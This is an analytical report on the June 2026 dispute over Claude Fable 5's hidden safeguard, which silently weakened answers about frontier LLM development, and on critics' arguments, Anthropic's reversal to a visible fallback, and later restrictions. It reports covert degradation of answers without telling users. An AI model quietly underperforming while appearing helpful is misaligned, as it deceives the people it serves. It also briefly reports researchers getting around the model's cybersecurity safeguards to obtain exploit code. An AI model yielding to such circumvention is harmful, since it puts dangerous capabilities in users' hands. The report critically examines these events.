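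In the longer passage that Willison reproduced on 10 June, Howard tested Anthropic's conduct against its stated worry. He objected that the company was using its best model to push the frontier forward while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. He added that he didn't want a slowdown himself and would prefer to "open it up and democratize it". Quiroz-Gutierrez wrongly presented Howard's criticism as a complaint that Anthropic's move would slow AI development.

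Howard's claim that the frontier would stand still doesn't hold. To compare the policies using invented numbers, suppose the leading company's best model scores 100 on some scale of ability and its closest rival's scores 90. Each company gains 10 points a year on its own, or 15 if it can use the top model for research.

| Who may use the top model for frontier research | Leader after two years | Rival after two years |
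|---|---|---|
| Only the leader (Anthropic's policy) | 130 | 110 |
| Only rivals (Howard's proposal) | 120 | 120 |
| Everyone | 130 | 120 |
| No one | 120 | 110 |

Howard's proposal would slow the frontier compared with Anthropic's policy, with the best model reaching 120 instead of 130. The frontier would still advance because the leader's staff could keep working with weaker tools. After two years the rival would catch up and then overtake the leader, and the ban would then apply to the rival. If the two kept trading places, each would have the top model's help about half the time, and the frontier would rise by about 12.5 points a year, faster than if no one used the top model for research.

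Howard wrote only that the leader shouldn't use its top model for frontier research, but he may have meant that it should stop this research altogether. Even if so, the rival would catch up in eight months and then set a new frontier. He would be closer to right if access only helped rivals copy the leader, since a copy usually ends up near the original, not ahead of it. But Anthropic was worried about help with research, which could take a rival past the frontier.

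His claim about power holds up much better. In the example, the leader's advantage doubles from 10 points to 20 under Anthropic's policy and disappears under his. The example probably exaggerates the difference, because rivals barred from Fable 5 could still get help from other models.

Anthropic could also answer that it cares who reaches the frontier as well as how fast it moves. Howard's "everyone else" includes the less careful developers that Anthropic feared helping. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the South China Morning Post that Chinese developers might find it "nearly impossible now" to speed up their own work with Anthropic's latest model (Shen 2026, *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs to create new hurdles*). Howard's proposal would give these developers full access, which he might welcome but Anthropic would not.

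The proposal would also be hard to enforce, because outsiders can't observe how Anthropic's staff use Claude, and a company could avoid the ban by keeping its best model out of public rankings. Still, Howard identified a real tension. If a company says AI development may be moving too fast while using the best available model to speed up its own, it needs to explain why its acceleration is safer than other people's.

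### Andrew Ng and the debt to open research

Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's former AI research team Google Brain, argued that Anthropic, like the rest of the field, had benefited from open research and was denying others the same benefit. He gave the example of the transformer, the design behind today's large language models, which his former team had freely published. He asked readers to imagine Microsoft forbidding people to write competing software with its tools, or Google forbidding them to use its search engine for work on a rival one. He found Anthropic's safety argument hollow and saw the restriction as a raw demonstration of power.

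One reply is that a company may choose whom it helps. Google published the transformer voluntarily, and Anthropic's use of it doesn't oblige Anthropic to help competitors with a product that was expensive to build. Anthropic also didn't try to stop anyone from reading or using published research. Google's own terms weaken Ng's analogy with Google, since they bar developers from building competing models with Gemini.

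That reply addresses the charge of unfairness but not Ng's practical warning that sudden changes would make people wonder whether they could build on any single company's model. He thought platforms succeed when developers see them as stable partners. The no-competition clause was nearly three years old, but enforcing it inside the model was new, as was a requirement that Anthropic keep Fable 5 users' data for 30 days. Someone who had built a research project around Claude could reasonably worry about the next change, even if Anthropic was entitled to make it.

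After the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, Ng predicted that businesses and governments would invest more in alternatives that nobody else can switch off, including open-source models. The order probably gave them much more reason to do so than Anthropic's restriction, which covered only a narrow range of work.

### The standing of AI safety

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI now at the Foundation for American Innovation, called it "shockingly hostile" to weaken help with machine-learning research without telling the user, according to Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work*. According to Goldman, he also thought Anthropic had greatly strengthened those who believe that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs".

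Ball was describing how the argument would look to others, and didn't say it was correct. It would look better because the safeguard served both safety and Anthropic's ban on competing models, so outsiders couldn't tell which had mattered more. Lambert concluded that the safeguard had much more to do with Anthropic's competitive position.

This could harm safety work unrelated to competition. If people start to see "safety" as a company's excuse for protecting its market, they may also dismiss filters against biological weapons, even though those filters bring the company little commercial gain. It's too early to say whether that happened, and one argument on X probably didn't change many minds permanently.

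Ball's view softened after Anthropic changed course. As thezvi reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Ball thought that Anthropic should have known better but had quickly done the right thing, and that its other safeguards were crude but basically necessary. Ball also compared the critics to the coalition against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that many open-source developers had opposed in 2024. thezvi considered Lambert's essay an example of this.

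### Did academics and open-model companies disagree?

University researchers and open-model companies made much the same complaints in June but needed different things from Anthropic. Lambert proposed a programme to give researchers access without the safeguards, and saw no reason to exclude academics or people at non-profits. He thought Anthropic's only valid concern was knowing who its customers were. Such a programme could remove the problem for a professor who wants to study how models learn, but it would do little for Prime Intellect, which trains models that others can use in place of Claude.

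It would be harder to tell whether the ban covers a non-profit that releases a general-purpose model, since its model may compete with Claude. Lambert had most recently worked at Ai2, the non-profit behind the open Olmo models, and he cited Olmo as a success for open science.

The best-known academics among the critics are Fei-Fei Li of Stanford and Boaz Barak of Harvard. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* lists them in a footnote, with Howard and others, as examples of people who voiced outrage or concern. The footnote doesn't quote them, so it doesn't show whether they objected to the secrecy, the restriction or both. Both also have industry ties, since Li co-founded the AI company World Labs and Barak has worked at OpenAI.

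Academics had particular reason to worry about benchmarking because they publish their measurements. Understanding AI reported that critics also worried that public-interest AI research would suffer. Companies were more likely to mention lost engineering help. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies AI chips and infrastructure, said Fable 5 was degrading its work on running models efficiently, according to The Next Web. This claim may have been a guess, because the SemiAnalysis post quoted by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East described Anthropic's policy but no test of the model.

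The two groups overlapped a good deal. Bakouch, who works at a company, made the argument about honesty, while Lambert, from the non-profit sector, made the one about market power. Too few named academics responded, and each said too little, to show that universities as a whole took a different position.

### The Researcher Reciprocity License

Mark Saroufim, who helps run GPU MODE, responded by restricting what AI companies may do with his community's work. The community writes kernels, or low-level chip code, and holds regular competitions, including one for which the chipmaker AMD put up $1.1 million. It publishes the problems and many of the entries, which AI companies could use to train models to write faster code.

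GPU MODE named its new licence, the June 9 Researcher Reciprocity License, after the date of Fable 5's release. GPU MODE summarises the licence as "If you train on it, you let us generate." According to GPU MODE's *Reference Kernels*, the licence adds one restriction to Open RAIL-S, an existing type of licence that allows free use of source code except for certain purposes. The restriction covers training, fine-tuning, distillation, generating synthetic training data and any other use of the project to improve an AI model or service.

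An AI company that wants to use the material must therefore let GPU MODE, its contributors and authorised researchers use the company's models, generate outputs, run benchmarks, publish research and explore their own ideas "on materially equal terms to ordinary users".

Anthropic could argue that it already complies, because its classifier reacts to the subject of a request and not to the person, so it treats a kernel programmer and an accountant the same if they ask the same question. GPU MODE could answer that equal treatment means little if only researchers ask such questions, and that the no-competition clause stops researchers from exploring some of their own ideas. The same objection would apply to OpenAI and Google, whose terms contain similar bans, but less to DeepSeek.

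GPU MODE put, or began to put, at least two projects under the new licence. These were Reference Kernels, the collection of competition problems, and *kernelbot-data*, a dataset of competition entries. In February 2026, *kernelbot-data* had a CC BY 4.0 licence, which let anyone train on the data if they gave credit. About four months later, Saroufim made a change labelled "Add researcher reciprocity license" to a proposed revision of the dataset. The site hosting it then listed the licence as "other", which suggests that GPU MODE had adopted the revision or was about to. There seems to be no record of anyone outside GPU MODE adopting the new licence.

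The change doesn't affect data already obtained under CC BY 4.0, because a licensor can't revoke that licence, so a company with the February version may keep training on it. To enforce the change for newer material, GPU MODE would have to discover that a company had trained on it, which is difficult when companies don't publish their training data. It might also have to persuade a court that the company needed permission, and the law on training with copyrighted material is unsettled.

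The licence also restricts people according to what they want to build, as Anthropic's terms do, so it doesn't meet the usual definition of open source. Saroufim could defend this as reciprocity, since a company can remove the restriction by giving researchers fair access. But a large AI company can probably manage without one community's kernels, so the licence would put real pressure on Anthropic only if many other projects adopted it.

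### Did researchers stop using Claude?

Some researchers avoided Fable 5, at least for a while, but nobody seems to have counted how many moved to other tools. A commenter on Lambert's second post, who works on language models for genomes, wouldn't try to talk to Fable 5. Another complained that the classifier flagged a question about why few people had followed up an obscure 2012 paper on reinforcement learning. These are single reports, and the first may have had as much to do with the biology safeguard as with the one on AI research.

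Microsoft also restricted Fable 5 internally, but for a different reason. The Decoder reported that the company objected to Anthropic's requirement to store users' prompts and the model's answers for up to 30 days. Microsoft continued to use other Claude models without this requirement.

Lambert's longer-term answer was to build alternatives. He wrote that the episode had motivated his colleagues who work on open models, and he cited Nemotron 3 Ultra, which Nvidia had released the week before, as a sign that the American open-model effort was gaining strength. Open models give researchers an eventual alternative, but not an immediate substitute for what Lambert called the smartest model available to the public.

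### Defenders and milder voices

Anthropic's staff left most of the public defence to outsiders. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes seeing no employee answer the critics in the first 24 hours, and calls this strange for a company known for open internal debate.

The most detailed defence of the restriction came from thezvi. He called the secrecy a serious mistake, but wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had "fully legitimate reasons" to stop others from developing frontier models with Fable 5, even if some of those reasons were commercial. He didn't think a company had to hide that it wanted to keep its best product from helping competitors.

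He also thought people were wrong to compare Fable 5 with the same model without safeguards. If Anthropic had found no safeguards it trusted, users would have had Opus 4.8 for all their requests, instead of for the few that triggered a fallback. This is a good defence of the biology and cybersecurity filters, because Anthropic considered the model too dangerous to release without them. It works less well for AI research, because Anthropic never said it would have withheld Fable 5 over this concern alone.

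A commenter on the LessWrong post made a similar point more lightly, suggesting that Anthropic should have called the model "Claude Mythos-early-limited" because people might then have been pleased to get a limited version early. The post's author agreed that reactions depend on what people compare a release with, and noted that AI researchers had grown used to having the latest models for their work.

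thezvi was impatient with critics who claimed they would never forgive Anthropic. He thought some of them had treated a bad but quickly corrected tradeoff as proof of bad character. He had a point about the loudest of them, but Lambert doesn't fit the description well. Lambert credited Anthropic for the quick change and explained which of his concerns remained.

Some people who replied to Brown's post defended the restriction itself, arguing that open models weaken safeguards. Once a developer has released a model's weights, others can train away its refusals, and the developer can't recall the copies. This is a serious objection to releasing a dangerous open model, but it doesn't show that all help with building open models is dangerous, since many are far less capable than Fable 5. A commenter on thezvi's review suggested another motive, that Fable 5 might have learned Anthropic's trade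 secrets from internal documents and could reveal them to people building rival models. Anthropic hadn't given this as a reason.

Andrej Karpathy and Ethan Mollick praised Fable 5, but neither defended the silent safeguard. Karpathy, who works for Anthropic and so was not a neutral judge, called the model "a major-version-bump-deserving step change forward". Mollick, who studies AI and innovation at Wharton, wrote that it outperformed nearly every other public model he had used by a considerable margin. Goldman noted that Mollick did not focus on the restrictions. Their praise helps explain why others were so angry, since researchers would have had little reason to care about losing access to a mediocre model.

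## Why did the complaint move Anthropic within two days?

Anthropic probably gave way so quickly because almost all its critics objected to the secrecy, which it could drop while keeping the restriction. Nobody outside the company knows how it reached the decision, so any explanation has to be inferred from the order of events, what Anthropic conceded and what it wrote afterwards.

### From the first posts to the apology

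The disputed paragraph was already circulating on Tuesday 9 June, on Hacker News and in Lambert's essay. Willison (2026) quoted it at 12:37 a.m. on 10 June and linked to Jonathon Ready's post, which must have been published earlier.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June, hour unknown | Anthropic releases Fable 5, and the first people quote the paragraph |
| 10 June, 00:37 | Willison quotes it on his blog |
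| 10 June, 11:27 | Kirsch writes the post whose text is missing from the recorded thread |
| 10 June, 15:23 | Willison quotes Jeremy Howard's proposal |
| 10 June, 17:43 | Fortune reports the backlash |
| 11 June, 03:45 | Willison links to Wired's report of the reversal |
| 11 June, 05:56 | ClaudeDevs posts its notice on X |

The table assumes that Willison's blog uses UTC, which is four hours ahead of New York in June and seven ahead of San Francisco. He added the ClaudeDevs notice to his post on the reversal as an update. That makes sense if the post's 3:45 a.m. timestamp is in UTC, because the post then went up two hours before the notice. It doesn't if the timestamp is in California time, because the notice would already have been almost five hours old. Whichever time zone the blog uses, his post on the reversal came 27 hours and 8 minutes after his first post on the paragraph.

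Fortune's first story, *Anthropic accused of ‘secret sabotage’ as Claude Fable 5 silently limits capabilities* (Goldman, 2026), narrows the time of the reversal further. Goldman wrote that Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment. Fortune later rewrote the story around the reversal but kept the original time stamp. A copy saved about three hours after publication still had no statement from Anthropic, so the company probably gave way between late afternoon and midnight, New York time. ClaudeDevs posted its notice at 10:56 p.m. on Wednesday, San Francisco time, according to the identification number in a link to it under *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*. That agrees with Understanding AI's "late on Wednesday evening".

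Kirsch's reply to Brown came somewhere in the middle of this sequence. Both men posted on 10 June, but the hours are unknown. When Kirsch published his other post at 11:27, the paragraph had been on Willison's blog for almost eleven hours. Brown's post had a far larger audience than Kirsch's reply, and Brown later spoke to Wired. In her first story, Goldman quoted Lambert, Dean Ball, Howard and Behnam Neyshabur, but not Kirsch.

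Kirsch's reply is also an unlikely cause because of what he said in it. He told Brown that the ban was old, which would have given anyone at Anthropic who read the reply a reason not to change course. Anthropic would almost certainly have changed course without him.

### An admission in Anthropic's own words

Customers who suspect a company has weakened its product usually have trouble proving it. In April, some of Claude's heaviest users complained that it had got worse. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) mentioned habituation, in which people come to expect more of a model and so notice more of its flaws. Such complaints can go unresolved for weeks because neither side can easily show whether the model or the user has changed.

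In June nobody had to run a test to show that the safeguards were hidden, because Anthropic had written that they would "not be visible to the user". Anyone could check the wording in a minute, and it was short enough to quote in a post or a headline.

Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* reproduces the full passage, which is three paragraphs long and contains several reassurances. People left most of them out when they shared it. Lambert's quotation in Interconnects ended before the estimate of affected traffic, though he accepted that few users were affected. Willison included the estimate but stopped before Anthropic's promise that Claude would still respond helpfully. Both quotations were fair, since the omitted sentences don't change what Anthropic had admitted.

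The protest came so fast partly because Anthropic disclosed the safeguard itself, in the system card. An undisclosed safeguard might have run for months before anyone had good evidence of it. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed out that Anthropic could easily have left it out of the card, and guessed that the company wanted to encourage OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar restrictions. Another guessed that complete secrecy would have alienated some of Anthropic's own researchers, and that a whistleblower would have done ten times as much damage to its reputation.

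### What the launch post left out

Anthropic's launch post introduced its list of three restricted subjects with the words "The following are the areas covered by the classifiers". *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* called the omission of frontier LLM development "quite misleading".

Anthropic could answer that every sentence in the list was accurate, since the silent safeguard involved no fallback and the post referred readers to the system card for the wider set of safeguards. Anthropic's claim that Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5 in sessions without a fallback is harder to defend. Those sessions could easily include some with silently weakened answers. For those sessions, the claim was wrong unless Mythos 5 had the same restriction, although the word "effectively" allows for some difference in performance.

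On the day of the release, the company edited the post to credit Dyno Therapeutics for material used in one of the biology tests. A copy from several weeks later still lists only three restricted subjects and shows no other recorded edit.

There is no evidence that Anthropic left the restriction out to deceive people. Whoever wrote the post may have been describing only the classifiers that customers would encounter. But the omission made the secrecy look worse, because Anthropic had hidden the safeguard's operation from users and also left it out of the announcement most of them would read. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi wrote that burying the disclosure was one of the things that had damaged trust.

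The omission probably made people angrier but wasn't the main cause of the protest. Willison's first post was about a model that "silently corrupts its replies", and he didn't mention the launch post. If Anthropic had added a fourth entry to its list, the same people would still have learned of the hidden weakening, perhaps an hour sooner.

### Few users, many readers

Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect fewer than 0.1% of organisations, but the people who worked there were unusually well placed to complain. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, nearly everyone in technical AI safety relies heavily on coding agents, and many AI researchers and engineers use Claude Code. The restriction therefore applied to a tool they used every day. Several also had newsletters, blogs or large followings on X.

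The secrecy enlarged this group, because people whose requests had never triggered the safeguard couldn't be sure of that. If Anthropic judged the likely reaction by the share of requests affected, it would have expected very little trouble. It did expect complaints about harmless requests being blocked. On the day of the release, its head of product management, Dianne Na Penn, told Fortune that the safeguards would initially block some of these and that the company was working on this. Goldman noted that she did not discuss the restriction on AI research.

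thezvi thought that Anthropic had presumably been surprised by the size of the reaction, as some outside commentators were. He put much of it down to "purity instincts", by which he meant a strong dislike of being told what one may not do, or of using a tool that isn't wholly on one's side. That may describe some of the angriest posts. It doesn't explain why people with no such dislike of restrictions, including thezvi himself, also thought the secrecy was unacceptable.

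Despite a large audience, the critics didn't get everything they wanted. Willison welcomed the reversal but wrote that Anthropic should drop this category of refusals entirely, which it didn't do.

### What the critics agreed on

Some open-model researchers and some AI safety experts objected to the same sentence, although the two groups disagree about much else, including whether a company should withhold dangerous abilities from the public. Even thezvi, who defended Anthropic's right to keep rivals from using its model, called the hidden weakening "a no good, very bad move".

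Nearly all of Anthropic's critics opposed the secrecy, but some could accept the restriction. Anthropic gave up the secrecy and kept the restriction. That choice is the best evidence that the breadth of the protest mattered.

It is also what one would expect if Anthropic had simply made the easiest concession. The company could extend its existing visible fallback to one more subject. Anthropic expected the change to produce more false positives, but it didn't have to help competitors or withdraw the model.

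The biology safeguard shows how much this may have mattered. Users complained about it from the start, and it affected far more people, but Anthropic took until August to narrow it. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes several weeks of rewriting the classifier's rules and consulting experts inside and outside Anthropic. The company also had to make sure the new version would withstand attempts to get around it. Promising to stop hiding a safeguard required none of this work, so Anthropic could do it as soon as it decided to.

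The two explanations are compatible. Doing nothing would have been damaging because the protest was so broad, and Anthropic already had a fallback it could offer. It's impossible to tell from one episode which mattered more.

### Money and rival tools

On 1 June, eight days before the release, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1, the document a company files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission before it sells shares to the public. It had not yet set the number of shares or their price. Fiegerman (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO after raising $65 billion*, reported that the latest funding round had valued Anthropic at $965 billion and that the company might go public before OpenAI.

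A company preparing to sell shares has good reason to end a public argument about its honesty, but also to keep competitors from using its best product. Stratechery describes the pessimistic case for AI companies, in which open models copy each expensive new model before its developer has recovered the cost. Investors with that worry might have welcomed the restriction. The filing could therefore explain what Anthropic did, but it could have explained a refusal to change anything almost as well. It also hadn't stopped Anthropic from introducing the safeguard.

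Earlier complaints about Claude Code may have made Anthropic more sensitive to this one. Goldman recalled that developers had accused the company earlier in 2026 of quietly making changes that degraded the tool. One such accusation might seem like a misunderstanding, but a second, backed by written proof, would make every later drop in quality look deliberate.

Dissatisfied users could also switch to Codex, OpenAI's competitor to Claude Code. Stratechery cites an estimate by SemiAnalysis that a $200 subscription bought $8,000 worth of usage from Anthropic and $14,000 worth from OpenAI. According to Axios, Anthropic had also recently moved its large business customers to prices based entirely on usage. It would therefore lose revenue as soon as their staff became reluctant to use Claude.

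This pressure was probably weaker than it sounds. Fable 5 was the best model available to the public, and Ben Thompson of Stratechery found that it made OpenAI's GPT-5.5 feel "small and dumb". Few organisations needed help with frontier LLM development, and two days was too short for many customers to leave. Anthropic had more to fear from a lasting loss of trust than from cancellations that week.

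The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military use of Claude, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had rejected the company's petition against the label earlier in June. Thompson suggested that the silent safeguard was also embarrassing in this context, because it showed Anthropic was able and willing to alter its models in secret to get its way, one of its critics' worst fears. But he made the argument after the reversal, and there is no sign that Anthropic had the dispute over the label in mind.

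All of these are circumstances in which Anthropic made its decision, and none is a proven cause.

### Anthropic's own explanation

In the notice that Willison reproduced, Anthropic attributed the secrecy to speed and precision, called it "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. It also told users, "You should have visibility into the safeguards we have in place, and why."

Anthropic's account of its original choice is believable. Penn had told Fortune on 9 June that the company wanted to make the model generally available as soon as it could, and it accepted an overly broad biology classifier for the same reason. In both cases it put up with a known defect in order to release sooner, but only the biology defect was visible to users.

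The notice doesn't explain the reversal nearly as well. Anthropic knew before the release that users wouldn't see the safeguard, because it had said so in the system card. Between Tuesday and Wednesday it learned how strongly people objected, but it didn't say how the protest had affected its judgement. thezvi graded the reversal A+, partly because Anthropic hadn't first tried to defend the mistake in public. He gave the explanation a B- because he wanted the company to take more responsibility for the error and say how it had happened.

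An Anthropic spokesperson gave Quiroz-Gutierrez of Fortune another reason for restricting this work, saying that the safeguards kept Claude from eroding the advantage the United States and its allies had in advanced chips and the software that runs them. This is a reason to refuse certain requests, but it has no bearing on whether to tell the user. The original paragraph did not mention foreign adversaries. Anthropic may have had them in mind all along, or it may have chosen the argument after the protest because it would persuade more people.

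Very little is known about how Anthropic made the decision. The LessWrong post's author, who knows people at Anthropic, supposed that staff had debated the safeguard fiercely before the release. If so, the people who lost that debate may have had an alternative ready on Wednesday, which would help explain why the company responded so quickly. No employee has confirmed this publicly. It is also unknown who approved the safeguard, who withdrew it, and whether any large customers complained privately.

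If Willison's timestamp is in UTC, Wired reported the change at least two hours before ClaudeDevs told developers, and one part of the change for API customers was still a few days away. Anthropic seems to have announced its decision before the replacement was ready, perhaps because reporters were asking. Or Wired may just have published before a notice that Anthropic had already planned for that night.

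## What did the reversal change, and what is still barred?

With the reversal, Anthropic stopped secretly weakening Fable 5's answers and began passing flagged requests to another model or refusing them openly. It still restricts help with frontier LLM development and forbids customers to build competing models with Claude. Its documents from October and November 2026 show that the restriction still applied to Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, but don't make clear whether it also applies to Fable 5.2, which came out in November.

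### What happens to a flagged request?

Under the revised safeguard, a classifier checks every request to Fable 5. Anthropic says in the October version of its help page that the check covers everything the model reads, including the user's latest message, files, web search results and memory. A harmless question could therefore trigger the classifier if an attached file contains training code.

In Anthropic's apps, an Opus model then answers instead. The user sees a notice, and a label on the reply names the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back to Fable 5. The flagged request is still part of the conversation and can trigger the classifier again, so Anthropic suggests editing it before switching back. Users can also turn off automatic switching. A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user decides whether to reword the request or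 send it to a weaker model.

On the API, Fable 5 refuses flagged requests by default. According to Anthropic's developer guide, the customer's software receives an empty reply with an explanation and a category label, which for this restriction is "frontier_llm". The reply counts as a successful response, so a program that checks only for errors could miss the refusal. Developers can write their own retry or have Anthropic's servers pass refused requests to another model. They can use the model Anthropic recommends, if it recommends one for that category, or list up to three of their own choosing.

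Once Anthropic's servers have handed over a conversation in this way, they usually send its later requests straight to the weaker model for about an hour. The replies to those requests include the name of the model that answered but not the marker that shows a handover, so developers will see the fallback only if their software checks the name. Anthropic had promised, in the notice Willison reproduced, that users would see the fallback every time.

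Outsiders can easily confirm that the visible fallback exists, but they would struggle to confirm that Anthropic has stopped secretly weakening other answers, because the original safeguard left no trace. There is no evidence that the secret weakening continued, and Anthropic would be taking a large risk by continuing it after a public apology.

### The system card before and after 11 June

Anthropic rewrote most of Section 1.5 of the system card but kept the examples of restricted work and the appeal to the terms of service.

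| | Original, 9 June | Revised, 11 June |
|---|---|---|
| Response to a flagged request | Fable 5 answers less effectively | An Opus model answers, or the API refuses |
| Notice to the user | None | A notice in the apps, a reason on the API |
| Examples of restricted work | Pretraining pipelines, distributed training infrastructure, chip design | The same |
| Work that Anthropic expected to spare | Most coding | Most AI development and research |
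| Estimated share of traffic | About 0.03% | No estimate |
| Building competing models | Already against the terms | Already against the terms |

Anthropic has not said how much traffic the visible safeguard affects. People still quote 0.03%, but Anthropic calculated that figure for a narrow, hidden safeguard.

Anthropic also changed its explanation. It had originally cited the ability of recent models to speed up their own development, but the revised section gives only the more general concern about accelerating AI and helping less careful developers. Anthropic also says there that it "prioritized robustness and coverage" in its classifiers so that it could launch Fable 5 sooner. That is true of the biology and cybersecurity classifiers, but for frontier LLM development it chose a narrow safeguard at launch and hid it, so someone who reads only the revised section could easily get the history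 wrong.

Anthropic updated the card again on 25 June. It corrected a description of alignment risk in the summary, among other things, but listed no change to Section 1.5.

### Did Anthropic drop its terms?

Anthropic abandoned the hidden weakening but did not drop or loosen the no-competition clause. Some headlines made this easy to misunderstand. Engadget, for example, reported that Anthropic had backtracked on a policy that "sabotaged" researchers' work, and described those affected as researchers using Fable 5 to create competing models. A hurried reader could conclude that Anthropic now allows them to create such models.

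Anthropic's consumer terms still contained the clause, word for word, on 25 June, two weeks after the reversal, and their effective date had not changed by October. For businesses, the latest evidence is a version of the developer guide from 24 November, in which Anthropic describes the restricted category as help with developing competing AI models, "which is restricted under Anthropic's commercial terms". As of early December 2026, there seems to be no record of a later change to either clause.

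Anthropic's guide describes the category by its purpose, which is competition, but the classifier reacts to the subject of a request. An academic whose small model doesn't compete with any other may therefore get a refusal that implies a breach of contract.

### Chips and foreign adversaries

After the protest, Anthropic also defended the restriction as a way to protect the American lead in chips over foreign adversaries. Its spokesperson told Quiroz-Gutierrez, for example, that someone might use Claude for "optimizing chips developed by those adversaries".

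Software can partly make up for a weaker chip. Suppose a chip could in theory do 100 units of work a second, but poor kernels limit it to 30. Better kernels that raised this to 60 would double its output on the same hardware. A model that writes good kernels could therefore help a country that can't buy the best American chips recover some of the lost computing power.

The national-security reason fits chip design well, as it does the help page's item on kernels for "certain non-standard chips". Anthropic doesn't name the chips. Chinese ones would be an obvious candidate, but the item might also cover an unusual design from a Californian start-up. The reason fits pretraining pipelines less well, since much of that work is collecting and cleaning text, which has little to do with whose chips the developer uses. Anthropic also didn't add the reason to the card's revised Section 1.5.

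Anthropic could hardly have made an exception for users from friendly countries, because it had no reliable way to check their nationality while they were using Claude. It had to admit this two days after the reversal, when the US government ordered it to block foreign nationals from using the model.

### The June suspension

The order of Friday 12 June, which led Anthropic to switch Fable 5 off for everyone, had nothing to do with competing models. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it followed a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

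Anthropic disputed that the method exposed any unusual danger. In its tests, Opus 4.8 and several other weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new cybersecurity classifier, which blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, as CBS News also reported in *Anthropic says Trump administration lifted restrictions*, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

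Anthropic announced the revised safeguard late on 10 June and planned to introduce it that week, so customers had at most two days with it before Fable 5 went offline for almost three weeks. Complaints from those two days provide little evidence of how the visible fallback worked in practice.

Fable 5 also returned with a new cybersecurity classifier, which Anthropic warned would flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. AI researchers do a lot of both, so from July onwards their work could trigger either this classifier or the rule on frontier LLM development. Anyone counting how often that rule interfered with research would need the category label from the API, because the cybersecurity classifier could also have caused Fable 5 to switch models.

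### More false positives, and who pays for them

Anthropic warned Fortune (2026) in June that users might see more false positives. It said it was working to reduce them quickly but didn't estimate how many there would be. Understanding AI judged that even after the change, Fable 5's filters were almost certainly stricter than those of any other frontier model.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi reported that in early use he couldn't ask Fable 5 about its own system card, which he found annoying, but that he had not otherwise triggered the classifiers. The card discusses biological weapons, hacking and AI development at length, so it is unclear which classifier blocked his questions.

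By September Anthropic considered this classifier one of its more accurate ones. Its help page lists frontier LLM development, biology and distillation among the categories with the lowest false positive rates, and its developer guide refers to "low volumes of false positives". Neither page gives a figure, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have published one elsewhere by early December.

Without a figure, these descriptions are hard to interpret. A low volume of mistakes may mean only that few people ask about the subject. If the classifier flagged 300 of a million requests and was wrong about half of them, it would make only 150 mistakes, but a researcher whose request it flagged would have a 50% chance of having been flagged by mistake.

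Anthropic may not count every harmless request that gets blocked as a mistake. When discussing cybersecurity in the Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". If it applies the same definition here and intends to block all detailed help with distributed training, then a student's request for such help with a small model is not a false positive.

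When the classifier stops a request on frontier LLM development before Fable 5 has written anything, Anthropic now charges the customer for the text the model read. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million input tokens, a request containing 50,000 tokens of code would cost 50 cents. If another model then answers, the customer pays for that too, although Anthropic gives a credit for some of the repeated processing. Anthropic doesn't charge for cybersecurity refusals that come before any output.

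The charge is meant to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. Someone who tried 10,000 versions of that request at full price would pay $5,000. The charge partly addresses the probing that Anthropic cited in June as its reason for secrecy. But a well-funded laboratory could easily afford it, and an academic must also pay when Anthropic's classifier wrongly flags a request.

### Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2

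Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September. In the summary and introduction of its system card, Anthropic names safeguards for biology and cybersecurity but not for frontier LLM development. The table of contents lists no counterpart to Section 1.5. It also has no separate heading for refusals to help with AI safety research, which Anthropic had tested in Fable 5.

Anthropic had not lifted the restriction, though those pages might suggest it had. In a version of the help page from 16 October, Anthropic lists "a narrow set of frontier LLM development tasks" among the subjects that trigger a fallback on both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Its examples are distributed training infrastructure, chip design and kernels for non-standard chips. They don't include pretraining pipelines, the first example in the system card. Anthropic may have narrowed the rule, but it introduces the examples with "such as",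 so researchers can't assume that it now permits work on pretraining pipelines.

There is less evidence about Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on 9 November, and Gangwar's *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* (2026) both describe strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, but neither mentions frontier LLM development in describing them. Anthropic's launch post for Fable 5 had also left out the restriction, so its absence from another announcement means little.

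Fable 5.2 most likely has the restriction too, since Anthropic kept it for Fable 5.1 and has announced no change of policy, but no public document seems to confirm this. The 24 November version of the developer guide omits Fable 5.2 from its list of models whose classifiers can refuse a request. But if Fable 5.2's cybersecurity and biology safeguards work as they did on earlier models, it has classifiers of some kind, so Anthropic had probably just not updated the list.

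The restriction may also have spread to cheaper models. The same list includes Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. Anthropic says it sets safeguards separately for each model and category, but it doesn't specify which models use "frontier_llm", one of five refusal categories. A researcher therefore can't tell from the guide whether Opus 5.5, for example, would refuse to help with a training cluster.

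### Could researchers get an exemption?

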